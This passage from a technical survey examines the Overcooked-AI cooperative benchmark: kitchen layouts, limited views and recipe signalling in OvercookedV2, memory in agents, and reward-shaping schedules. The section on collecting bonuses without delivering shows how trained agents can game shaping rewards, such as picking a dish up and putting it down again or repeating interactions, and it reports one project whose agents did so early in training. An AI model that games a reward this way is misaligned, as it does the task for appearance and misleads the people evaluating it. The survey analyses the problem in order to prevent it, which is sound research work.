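In Distant Tomato, the team can serve soups of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice, and agents trained only to maximise the score learned to cook nothing else. A human partner might still prefer tomatoes, but when a human started a tomato soup, these agents often added an onion, which made the soup worthless.

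The effect on the score can be large. With a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, three standard kinds of agent averaged between 16 and 23 points, while Yu and colleagues' agent averaged 278. This partner is an extreme case, but it exposes a weakness in the standard agents that wouldn't show up in kitchens with only onions.

Many Orders has several recipes and three pots. With human partners, the standard agents tended to ignore the middle pot and took only one or two soups from it per game. Yu and colleagues' agent took between five and six, and its team scored about 60 points more. Agents also left a useful pot unused in Asymmetric Advantages.

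Other additions change the geometry. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners, introduced three:

- Bothway Coordination is based on Forced Coordination, but both cooks can reach onions and pots. The dishes and the hatch remain on one side, so the cooks still need each other, but they spend less time waiting and have more ways to share the work.
- Blocked Corridor joins its two halves by a passage that only one cook can use at a time.
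- Asymmetric Coordination enlarges Asymmetric Advantages and puts the dishes closer to the right cook, who can pass them to the left cook for serving.

Ni and colleagues used the first of these but dropped the other two, because they had trouble training good players there in a reasonable time with their method. They also added Large Room, where walking distances are long and cooks do better if each stays in their own area. Dropping kitchens where training fails makes sense when the agents also serve as test partners, but it makes the remaining set easier.

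*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses Pipeline alongside Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Pipeline requires a longer chain of handovers before an onion reaches a pot. With three players, agents trained with two standard methods scored 68% and 63% lower than a simple handwritten passing routine. A person can easily think of this routine, but an agent has to discover that putting an onion down is useful because of what two other players might do with it later.

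Sheng and Paleja also made three- and four-player versions of several kitchens. These can test whether an agent can join two people who are already coordinating with each other, which two-player games can't. Ten pairs of people each played with three agents. Sheng and Paleja's agent did significantly better than both alternatives in three-player Forced Coordination, but not in three-player Pipeline or Asymmetric Advantages. With one human and one agent, the only significant differences were in Pipeline.

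Their scores shouldn't be compared with those from the original game. All twelve of their self-play runs in the two-player Asymmetric Advantages scored 596, which isn't a multiple of 20, so the figure probably includes training bonuses. Layouts that share a name may also be quite different tasks. With three players, self-play in Asymmetric Advantages averaged only 188, a drop too large to be explained by an extra cook getting in the way.

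*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) combines forced cooperation with a choice of recipe. In its kitchen, the team can make one of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook's side. The cooks can't discuss which salad to make, and if both chose at random, they would match one time in three. In Forced Coordination, by contrast, the map and the single recipe determine who should supply what.

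The same pair plays several episodes in a row, so each player can respond to the other's earlier choices. This makes the kitchen well suited to studying how partners adapt to each other, but only the first episode tests zero-shot coordination.

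## Deciding what each agent sees: full view and hidden information

In the original Overcooked-AI, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the researcher only has to choose how to encode it as numbers for a neural network. In later versions, the researcher also chooses what to hide and from which cook. A paper should report both choices, because either can change the score.

### Two encodings of a fully visible kitchen

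Carroll and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning agents a stack of 20 masks, each a grid the size of the kitchen that records one aspect of the state, such as where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the dispensers are, or what lies on the counters. They call this encoding lossless because it keeps the whole state. The agent's own position has a separate mask, so the two cooks receive different stacks for the same kitchen.

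The input size depends on the layout. Cramped Room has 20 cells including the counters, so its 20 masks contain 400 numbers. Counter Circuit has 40 cells, so its masks contain 800. A network built for one kitchen can't take input from the other without padding. The current package uses 26 masks, partly because it also has to represent tomatoes, so a network from 2019 doesn't fit the newer encoding even in the same kitchen.

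For the models that copied human play, Carroll and colleagues instead used a hand-made list of 64 numbers. They had only 12 to 17 usable games per layout and expected a shorter input to help the models generalise. The breakdown in the table fits their description and adds up to 64.

| What the numbers describe | Count |
|---|---|
| Where the nearest onion, dish, soup, onion dispenser, dish dispenser and serving hatch are, relative to each cook | 24 |
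| Where the nearest pot is that is empty, has one onion, has two onions, is cooking or is ready, relative to each cook | 20 |
| Which way each cook faces, and whether there are empty counters next to them | 16 |
| Where the partner is, relative to the agent | 2 |
| The agent's own position | 2 |

In the current package, this list has 96 numbers.

The 64 numbers include only the onion nearest to each cook, so a model may not be able to tell whether the central counter of Counter Circuit holds one onion or three. They also indicate that a pot is cooking but not how much time is left, so a soup that needs 19 more timesteps looks the same as one that needs only one.

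A human proxy trained on this list therefore has less information than the agent it is used to test, even though the game is fully observable. If the proxy fetches a dish too early, the mistake may come from the encoding rather than from the behavior of the people it copies. The missing information might be one reason the 2019 human models did badly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the cooks have to keep track of items on the counters, but Carroll and colleagues didn't test that.

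### What a full view doesn't show

Even a lossless encoding doesn't include the partner's policy or the move they are about to make. If the partner is standing in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, the encoding is the same whether they intend to walk clockwise or counterclockwise. The agent sees the partner's choice only at the next timestep, when the two may already have blocked each other.

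How much this matters depends on whether the agent knows its partner. Suppose the partner always follows the same policy $\pi_2$, which depends only on the current state. From the agent's side, the partner is then just part of the kitchen's dynamics:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent this way by building a model of a human into the game. The agent can play optimally from the current state alone, because earlier timesteps add no useful information.

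With a stranger, the agent doesn't know which policy it is facing. If there are several candidates, it can work out how likely candidate $k$ is from the partner's past actions:

$$P(k\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;P(k)\prod_{u<t}\pi_k(a_{2,u}\mid s_u).$$

The current state usually doesn't include what the partner did earlier, so an agent may benefit from memory even when it sees the whole kitchen. A recurrent network provides this memory by carrying information from one timestep to the next, whereas a feed-forward network chooses each action from the current observation alone.

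Ni and colleagues found evidence for this in seven fully observable layouts. Their agent observes its partner and picks the most suitable of several specialised policies. They varied how far back the agent could look when picking, from one timestep to all 400, and longer windows generally gave higher scores. Longer windows should help most with partners who keep the same strategy throughout. People learn during the game, so old observations of them can become misleading.

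### Why papers write the game as a Dec-POMDP

Many later papers describe Overcooked-AI as a Dec-POMDP, the general model of a team whose members act separately and share one reward. Gessler and colleagues define it as

$$(n,\ \mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ T,\ \mathcal O,\ O,\ R,\ \gamma).$$

There are $n$ agents, a set of states $\mathcal S$, and a set of actions $\mathcal A$ for each agent. The function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R$ gives the shared reward. $\mathcal O$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ determines which of them each agent receives. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less during training. Papers usually report scores as undiscounted sums of rewards.

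In the original game, $n$ is 2, $\mathcal A$ contains the six actions, and $O$ gives both cooks the full state. A researcher can hide information by changing only $O$, so the notation is convenient for testing both versions, as Ni and colleagues do.

The model also fits the original game because the cooks choose their actions separately. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are what the two cooks have seen and done so far, the probability of a pair of actions is

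$$\pi(a_1,a_2\mid h_1,h_2)=\pi_1(a_1\mid h_1)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid h_2).$$

No central controller assigns the jobs, but with a full view, each cook could in principle work out every optimal joint plan from the current state and play its part in one of them. Gessler and colleagues point out that two such cooks fail only if they pick incompatible plans.

### Why a memorised sequence can be enough

Since the original game's rules are deterministic, the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions:

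$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_{1,t},a_{2,t}).$$

The start is also fixed, so two lists of 400 actions determine everything that happens in the episode, including the score. We can record what each cook does when the best possible pair of policies plays, using their highest-scoring episode if the policies involve chance. Two cooks who repeat these lists without ever looking at the kitchen will score at least as much as the original pair does on average.

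A policy like this, which depends only on the timestep and on which cook is acting, is open-loop. Even a perfect self-play score therefore doesn't show that either cook pays attention to the other. Gessler and colleagues take this argument from earlier work on a StarCraft benchmark.

The pair's routine for Cramped Room in the section on rules could be such a list. It works only if both cooks keep exactly to the timing, and a single delay can ruin it within four timesteps. Suppose cook 1 stays in *b* for one extra timestep. Cook 2 tries to step into *b*, stays in *e* instead, and then tries to add an onion to a pot that isn't in front of them. The next action on the list is "left", which takes cook 2 to *d* instead of *a*. The one after that is "interact", which should pick up a second onion but now puts the first one down on a counter.

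The argument shows that a memorised sequence is enough for a top score, not that trained agents memorise one. A feed-forward agent in the original game responds to the state of the kitchen. But a pair that always trains together passes through much the same states in every episode, so each state can cue the next step, and the agents get little practice in other states. Gessler and colleagues attribute much of the SP-XP gap in the original layouts to these unfamiliar states.

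A simple way to check whether an agent has learned only one sequence of actions is to start the cooks in random cells or make one of them pause at random. Such an agent should then do much worse.

### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that agents would have to exchange information to score well. The cooks still make and deliver soup, but an episode can now go as follows:

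1. The program picks a recipe of three ingredients at random. All the recipes on the layout's list are equally likely.
2. It places each cook in a random cell that they can reach, facing a random direction.
3. Each cook sees only the cells within a set view radius. In the main experiments the radius is two, which gives a square of five by five cells with the cook in the middle.
4. A block called the recipe indicator displays the recipe, but only to a cook who is close enough to see it.
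5. Some layouts also have a button that reveals the recipe for a limited time. Pressing it costs the team points.
6. The right soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. After a correct delivery, the program can pick a new recipe.

Researchers can switch most of these features on or off, so two papers that both use "OvercookedV2" may involve very different games. The training bonuses also depend on the recipe.

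The penalty is there to stop a cook from ignoring their partner and guessing. With two equally likely recipes, a cook who picks one at random each time is right half the time, and the average delivery is worth nothing:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 20+\tfrac12\cdot(-20)=0.$$

Gessler and colleagues expect the same result for a cook who alternates between the two soups. That is true if the recipe stays the same for the whole episode. But in their main experiments the recipe can change during an episode, and they describe this as happening after each *successful* delivery. If so, alternating does better than guessing. After a wrong delivery the recipe stays the same, so the other soup, which comes next, is certain to be right. After a correct delivery, the next soup has an even chance. If $p$ is the long-run share of correct deliveries, then

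$$p=\tfrac12\,p+(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac23.$$

The cook earns about 6.7 points per delivery without any information from the partner, or about 67 points over ten deliveries. A modest positive score in a kitchen where one cook can reach everything therefore doesn't prove that the cooks communicated.

Researchers can check this with two extra runs, one with the indicator hidden from both cooks and one with it visible to both. The first run measures how much the pair can score without the information, and the second measures how much they could score if they could share it without difficulty.

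### Why limiting the view isn't enough

If the starting state is fixed and nothing is random, limiting each cook's view radius isn't enough to make the original kitchens a test of communication. The open-loop argument still applies, since cooks who can succeed by following a fixed sequence of actions don't need to see anything.

Random starts rule out a single memorised sequence, but the hidden information may still be easy to get. In Cramped Room, a cook with a view radius of two always sees its partner. From *b* it sees the entire room, and from any other floor cell at most one column of counters can be out of view. Counter Circuit hides more, since a cook at the pots can't see the onion dispensers or a partner at the far end of the lower corridor. But the dispensers never move, and the cook can walk over and look.

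Gessler and colleagues trained agents on all five original layouts with a view radius of two and random starts. In self-play, the agents scored about as well as the 2019 agents had with a full view, or better. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all of them used both pots, which earlier agents had struggled to do. They also had a better network than the 2019 agents, so the limited view may still have lowered their scores. The results do show that agents can handle these layouts fairly well with a limited view.

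The cooks only need to communicate when one has information that the other needs and can't easily get. The recipe indicator creates this situation. The recipe is random, so nobody can memorise it, and the layout can keep the indicator out of one cook's sight.

Hiding the recipe from one cook doesn't guarantee a hard problem. In an adapted version of Asymmetric Advantages, for example, only the cook on the right sees the recipe indicator, but the cook on the left can wait to see which ingredients go into the pot. Gessler and colleagues consider this a straightforward solution that also works with unfamiliar partners, so they designed harder layouts.

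### Three ways to pass on a recipe

The new layouts come in three families, each with a simple and a more complex version. In every layout, one cook knows the recipe and the other doesn't. The families differ in how the first cook can inform the second.

In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press the button to show its partner the recipe, so the two need no agreement about what the signal means. Gessler and colleagues call such communication grounded. Two agents that train together will tend to avoid the penalty for pressing the button by developing a private code, such as putting an onion on the middle counter to ask for onion soup. The button is the better choice with a stranger, who wouldn't know the code.

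Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks receive feedback when a delivery is correct. No code fixed in advance will work with every partner, but the cooks can use this feedback to work one out during the game. Suppose the informed cook puts an onion on the counter, and the partner guesses that this means onion soup. If the delivery is correct, both can keep using the code. If it isn't, and there are only two recipes, the partner knows that the onion stands for the other soup. One delivery can be enough to establish the code, as long as the informed cook uses the onion consistently and the partner remembers what happened.

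Demo Cook has neither the button nor the delivery signal. The informed cook shows the recipe by starting to make it, and the partner has to infer it from the ingredients. This is probably the most natural of the three for people, who often work out what somebody is cooking by watching them.

### How the first agents scored

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods, with ten training runs each. The first was ordinary self-play. The second, state augmentation, also used self-play but started episodes from situations that came up when separately trained agents played together. The third was other-play, which here randomly swapped the two recipe ingredients in each agent's view. The fourth was fictitious co-play, which trains one agent to work with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

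Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
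| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The approximate figure for Demo Cook Wide is the cross-play score plus the reported gap.

In Grounded Coordination Simple, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their training partners and −55 with agents from other runs. A score below zero means the wrong deliveries outweighed the right ones. This can happen when two agents use opposite codes, because the partner then misreads every signal and does worse than if it had guessed. In recordings of the games, Gessler and colleagues saw some pairs repeatedly deliver the wrong soup and others stop working. The results varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 124 points.

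State augmentation made little difference in some layouts, which supports the conclusion that familiarity with more situations isn't enough. But in Demo Cook Simple, it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, about two thirds of the self-play score. Much of the difficulty there seems to come from unfamiliar situations, so that layout is a weaker test of communication than the other five.

Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play score in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time layouts, but its scores were low. In Grounded Coordination Simple it scored 46 points, about what a cook could earn by alternating soups for seven deliveries. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger partner population might have helped, since theirs had only eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training.

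The table also shows why the SP-XP gap should be reported with the self-play and cross-play scores. In Demo Cook Simple, fictitious co-play has the smallest gap of any method, but only because it scored just 22 points in self-play and 1 in cross-play.

### Do the agents use hidden information?

A layout can hide information that the agents do not need. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for signs of this in 37 scenarios from several cooperative benchmarks. The scenarios included the five original Overcooked layouts and eleven from OvercookedV2 (the same five kitchens and six new ones). In each scenario, the team trained feed-forward and recurrent agents with standard methods, ten times per set-up, and analysed how the trained pairs behaved.

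One of their measures concerns private information. It asks how much better one could predict cook 2's next action by also knowing what cook 1 has seen and done, given that one already knows everything cook 2 has seen and done. In the notation of information theory, this is

$$I(h_1,o_1;\,a_2\mid h_2,o_2),$$

where $h$ stands for a cook's past observations and actions, and $o$ for the current observation. To obtain a baseline, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and repeated the calculation. They counted a scenario as positive if the original value was above the average for the shuffled data.

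| Result | Original layouts | OvercookedV2 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's information helps predict actions | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| A teammate's past helps predict actions | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| Memory significantly improves the score | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

Tessera and colleagues take the rise from 1 in 5 to 9 in 11 as a sign that OvercookedV2 does what its designers intended. One would expect a rise, but there is reason not to rely on the exact counts. A scenario counts as positive if either cook shows the effect under any of the training set-ups, which is a lenient standard.

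The other, more fundamental reason is that each cook chooses an action from their own observations and memory, plus chance. Once cook 2's observations and memory are fully taken into account, nothing cook 1 knows can improve the prediction of cook 2's action, so the exact value of the measure is zero in every layout. A positive result must therefore come from estimating it with limited data. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased in small samples and use the shuffled data to correct for this. But shuffling also breaks the link between a cook's actions and their own observations, so it doesn't isolate the partner's contribution. The measure may still reflect how closely the cooks' behaviour is connected, but it doesn't show how much private information passed between them.

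The measure in the second row of the table avoids this problem because it leaves out the current observations, so a partner's past can help predict a cook's action by changing what the cook sees now. The measure also rises in OvercookedV2, which makes the overall pattern more convincing.

### Do the agents need memory?

The last row of the table seems to contradict Gessler and colleagues. They added a recurrent layer to their network because they thought agents needed one, for example to remember the recipe after walking away from the indicator. Tessera and colleagues compared recurrent and feed-forward agents. These are the median differences in score for the five original kitchens, where a negative number means the recurrent agents did worse.

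| Layout | Full view | Limited view |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0 | −26 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | −220 | −20 |
| Coordination Ring | −40 | 31 |
| Forced Coordination | 0 | −6 |
| Counter Circuit | −36 | −9 |

The largest gain, 31 points in Coordination Ring, wasn't statistically significant. In the six new layouts, the differences ranged from −61 in Demo Cook Simple to 1 in Test-Time Wide.

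Memory could still be useful despite these results. A recurrent network can do everything a comparable feed-forward one can by ignoring its memory, so its 220-point deficit in Asymmetric Advantages, equal to eleven soups, is probably because it was harder to train. The same difficulty could cancel out a real benefit of memory in other layouts. Tessera and colleagues stress that their results describe agents trained with particular methods, not what the game requires.

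Gessler and colleagues didn't test the recurrent layer separately from their other changes to the network, which included adding three layers that process each cell of the grid before the network combines neighbouring cells. They report that these three layers significantly improved performance, and that the older design had struggled to follow the recipe even with a full view. Their better results may therefore come more from these layers than from memory.

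Objects in the kitchen can also reduce how much a cook has to remember. A cook who sees that the recipe is onion soup and picks up an onion no longer has to remember the recipe, because the onion is in their hands. Once the onion is in the pot, anybody nearby can see which soup is under way. Partners who trained together can leave an ingredient on a counter as a reminder. A feed-forward agent can respond to all of these cues.

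This works less well with a stranger. In the Test-Time layouts, a cook has to remember which signal came before which delivery, and the kitchen doesn't normally record this. Tessera and colleagues scored only pairs that had trained together and had already settled on a code. So it is quite possible that memory adds little in self-play but is essential for working out a code with someone new. Neither team compared recurrent and feed-forward agents in cross-play, which would test this directly.

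### Newer results with a limited view

Ni and colleagues tested their agents in seven kitchens where onion soup was the only recipe, with a full view and then with a limited one. Average scores with unfamiliar partners were lower when the view was limited. Their method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole partner population in all seven kitchens with the limited view and in six with the full view. Because there is only one recipe, neither cook has to tell the other what to make, so the lower scores may come partly from cooks having more trouble finding things rather than from poorer coordination.

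*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses Demo Cook Simple, where the recipe matters. Its method, MATE, builds on other-play and lets each agent see which parts of the kitchen its partner's network is focusing on. During training, it also rewards agents for focusing on relevant objects just before their partner does. An uninformed cook can then see which ingredient its partner is focusing on.

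| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 168 | 104 |
| Other-play | not given | 117 |
| Self-play with a strong incentive to vary actions | not given | 125 |
| MATE | 143 | 132 |

MATE had the highest cross-play score, but its lead is uncertain. The third-place method scored only 7 points less, with a standard error of 14. MATE's results were much more consistent, with a standard error of 3. The agents could share their focus only where their views overlapped, which happened in about 262 of the 400 timesteps.

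MATE agents also receive information that the others don't. Each one needs a partner that broadcasts its focus, which a person playing through an ordinary web interface doesn't do. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with other AI agents, so these scores don't measure how well it would work with people.

Benintendi and colleagues' result for other-play may be more useful to other researchers. They got a cross-play score of 117 in the same kitchen where Gessler and colleagues had reported 47, and they attribute the gain to a change in the encoding. The earlier encoding placed the visible cells at their actual position on a map of the whole kitchen, with zeros everywhere else. Benintendi and colleagues kept only the visible area and centred it on the agent. They found that agents using the older encoding developed additional conventions tied to particular places in the kitchen, which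 other-play didn't prevent because it only swapped the ingredients.

The two experiments also used different networks and image formats, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a paper needs to report both an agent's view radius and whether the view is centred on the agent or placed on a map of the kitchen, since agents with the same radius may learn quite different conventions.

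## Training on a sparse reward: bonuses and their removal

The game gives a reward only for delivered soups, so an agent that starts out acting at random may play many episodes without receiving one. Bonuses for useful steps get training started, and researchers usually reduce them to zero as the agent improves.

One soup takes at least nine successful interactions: six to pick up and place the three onions, and three to pick up a dish, scoop the soup and deliver it. In Forced Coordination, passing the three onions and the dish between players adds eight more.

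In the section on rules, the lone cook in Cramped Room made 24 moves for the first soup, not counting the wait while it cooked. A cook who picks among the six actions at random has a $6^{-24}$ chance, about $2\times10^{-19}$, of making those exact moves in order. Many other sequences also lead to a soup, so the chance of making one is far higher. But random actions also undo progress, since a cook carrying an onion who presses "interact" in front of an empty counter puts the onion down again.

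The agent learns little even from a lucky delivery. In the lone cook's routine, the first onion goes into the pot 33 timesteps before the delivery. Reinforcement learning makes all the actions that preceded the reward more likely, including the pointless ones, and the agent needs many deliveries to separate the useful actions from the rest. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, which is harder with two agents because both are exploring at once.

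### The usual bonuses

Carroll and colleagues rewarded putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and scooping the soup. Their paper doesn't give the amounts. The usual values are 3, 3 and 5 points, which appear in the tutorial *Overcooked* in its code for the official package. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses the same values, taken from JaxMARL, a library with its own version of the game.

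| Step | Bonus | Times per soup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an onion in the pot | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Pick up a dish while a soup is cooking | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Scoop the finished soup | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All bonuses for one soup | | | 17 |

Researchers can change these values, so it is worth checking them in the installed version. The tutorial's code also lists three bonuses for being near a dish dispenser, a pot or a soup, all set to zero. Other projects use different amounts. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the paper behind fictitious co-play, uses tomatoes as the ingredient, and its only bonus is 1 point for each tomato put in the pot. That makes 3 bonus points per soup instead of 17.

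### Reducing the bonuses to zero

The reward during training is the sparse reward plus a weighted shaped reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{sparse}}_t + a(t)\,r^{\text{shaped}}_t,\qquad a(t)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{t}{H}\right).$$

Here $t$ counts the timesteps of training so far, across all episodes, and $H$ is the timestep at which the bonuses reach zero. The weight $a(t)$ falls linearly, so the total reward for each soup shrinks during training until it is just the game's own 20 points.

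| Stage of the schedule | $a(t)$ | Bonuses per soup | Total per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 17 | 37 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 8.5 | 28.5 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Carroll and colleagues used a different $H$ for each kitchen and training method. In population-based training, they trained three agents with one another and regularly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best. The table gives $H$ in millions of timesteps.

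| Layout | Self-play | Population-based training | Training with a human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2.5 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2.5 | 5 of 11 | 6 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.5 | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.5 | 7 of 8 | 4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.5 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

In the middle column, the second number is the length of the whole training run for each agent.

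For self-play, 2.5 million timesteps are 6,250 episodes. The program played 30 games in parallel and updated the policy after every 12,000 timesteps, or one episode in each game. The bonuses therefore took about 208 updates to disappear, shrinking by about 0.5% of their original size each time.

These schedules were used for the 2019 simulation results. The agents that played with real people had slightly different settings, because the team improved the settings after the user study and didn't repeat it. The lab's own training program is deprecated, according to PyPI's *Cooperative multi-agent environment based on Overcooked*, so anyone starting a new experiment has to choose a different one and check how it handles the bonuses.

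### Collecting bonuses without delivering

An agent may learn to collect bonuses instead of delivering soup, though the usual bonus values limit the incentive to do so. A pot holds only three onions, so the cooks have to scoop out the soup before they can earn more from that pot. But they could then leave the soup on a counter and start the next one.

Suppose a soup earns $B$ bonus points and takes $k$ timesteps from start to delivery, and the cooks save $d$ of those timesteps by not delivering it. Skipping the delivery earns more per timestep only if

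$$\frac{B}{k-d}>\frac{B+20}{k},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{d}{k}>\frac{20}{B+20}.$$

With $B=17$, skipping delivery would earn more only if delivery took up more than 54% of the cooks' time. The lone cook in Cramped Room spends 3 of every 39 timesteps on it. An agent that has learned to scoop soup but not to deliver it may leave soups undelivered for a while, but it will earn more once it learns to deliver them. *Overcooked Project*, a student project, reports that its agents exploited the bonuses early on but eventually learned that delivering soup brought the most reward. This is only one informal observation, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

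The dish bonus is easier to exploit. If every dish picked up during cooking earned 3 points, a cook could repeatedly put down and pick up the same dish at a counter. Over 20 timesteps of cooking, that would earn 30 points, more than the soup itself. Yu and colleagues count a dish pickup as useful only if, among other conditions, no dishes are lying on the counters, so putting a dish down ends the bonuses. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes its bonus only as 3 points for picking up a plate, so it is unclear whether the code has a similar safeguard.

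Broader bonuses are riskier. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) uses a partially observable version of the game in which cooks see only the objects in their own room. Both cooks receive 0.5 points whenever either one interacts with an object, 1 point when a recipe progresses, and 10 points for a served dish. If picking up and putting down both count as interactions, a cook can earn as much by picking up and putting down the same object 10 times as by serving a dish.

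### Removing the bonuses too early or too late

If the bonuses disappear when an agent reliably puts onions in the pot but has delivered only a few soups, it no longer earns anything for most of what it has learned. Carroll and colleagues' training also included an incentive to keep actions varied, as is common with PPO. This incentive can gradually weaken behavior that no longer earns a reward.

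If the bonuses last too long, the agent has little time to train on the score it will be judged on. In Forced Coordination, the 2019 population-based agents received bonuses for 7 million of their 8 million timesteps. If training stops before $a(t)$ reaches zero, the final policy is trained for the mixed reward.

Carroll and colleagues don't compare different schedules, so their values work but may not be the best. The differences between layouts suggest that a schedule tuned for one kitchen should be checked before it is used in another. The simplest check is to plot deliveries during training and see whether they drop as the bonuses fade. Different schedules also complicate comparisons between methods, since a new method that has bonuses for twice as long as its baseline may owe some of its advantage to the schedule.

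### Rewarding one cook or both

The bonuses can go to the cook who took the step or to both cooks. The choice matters most in Forced Coordination, where the left cook has the onions and dishes and the right cook has the pots. If each cook keeps their own bonuses, and the dish bonus applies only at the dispenser, the rewards for one soup are as follows.

| | Left cook | Right cook |
|---|---|---|
| Individual bonuses | 3 | 14 |
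| Shared bonuses | 17 | 17 |

With individual bonuses, the left cook earns nothing for passing onions until the team delivers a soup, even though passing onions is the hardest thing to discover in this kitchen. With shared bonuses, the left cook gets 3 points whenever a passed onion reaches a pot.

Sharing bonuses also makes it harder for a cook to learn which of its own actions helped, because it gets points for things its partner did alone. In kitchens where both cooks can do everything, individual bonuses are more informative, but they give each cook a reason to compete for the rewarded jobs. For example, both may go for a dish even though only one cook can scoop a given soup.

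The tutorial's code instead adds the first player's bonuses to both players' rewards and discards the second player's. In Forced Coordination, a soup would bring each cook 3 or 14 bonus points, depending on which side the first player is on. The code also doesn't reduce the bonuses over time, so an experiment that uses it unchanged trains on them to the end.

### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

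In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The researcher gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Progress earns points, and losing that progress costs points.

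The proof is short. Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because all the terms in between cancel. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, in episodes of finite length the final state must have a potential of zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can't make one policy better than another. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) puts the result in terms of single actions: the value of every action available in state $s$ shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, and their order stays the same.

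The usual Overcooked bonuses don't have this form. Suppose some potential $\Phi$ produced them. If both cooks stand still from any state $s$ until the episode ends, they earn no bonuses, but by the formula their bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s)$. So $\Phi(s)$ must be zero for every state, and so must every bonus. This contradicts the 3 points earned for putting an onion in a pot.

This doesn't prove that the bonuses do any harm in these kitchens. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to several players and proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But "necessary" here means that for any other kind of bonus, there is some game whose solution it changes. The earlier calculation suggests that the usual bonuses don't make it worthwhile to skip deliveries. They could still change which of two routines scores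 higher when both deliver about equally often, but this effect shrinks as their weight falls.

Researchers could turn the usual bonuses into the safe form by subtracting them again later. The potential would be the number of bonus points earned so far for the soups in progress. Without discounting, the onions, dish and scoop still earn 17 points, but delivering the soup removes that potential, so the reward for the delivery step is $20-17=3$. The total reward for a soup is then exactly 20 points. A cook who puts down a dish loses the 3 points for picking it up, so handling it repeatedly earns nothing. If the episode ends with three onions in a pot, the team loses the 9 points it earned for them. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the 2019 experiments, the team also loses about 0.09 points for each timestep those onions stay in the pot.

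Annealing lets the bonuses distort the reward at first, then removes them and relies on the agent to unlearn any bad behavior in the remaining training time. Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, but someone has to design a potential that helps, and Urgun and Gungor consider this impractical to do by hand in a changing kitchen with several agents.

Neither approach controls which convention the agents learn. Under the 2014 theorem, potential-based bonuses preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Both cooks walking clockwise may be one equilibrium, and both walking counterclockwise another. The bonuses can still affect which one a training run reaches first.

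### Recognising a score that includes bonuses

Researchers should count only the 20 points per delivery when they test agents. The bonuses are a guess about which steps help, and an agent that takes those steps without serving soup has failed at the task. Papers also use different bonuses, so scores that include them aren't comparable.

Several checks can reveal such a score:

- In the original game, the score of a single episode is always a multiple of 20. The average over 100 episodes must therefore be a multiple of 0.2.
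- No pair can score more than 300 in 400 timesteps of Cramped Room under the original rules. A pair that delivers 13 soups scores 260, but with all the usual bonuses included the figure would be 481.
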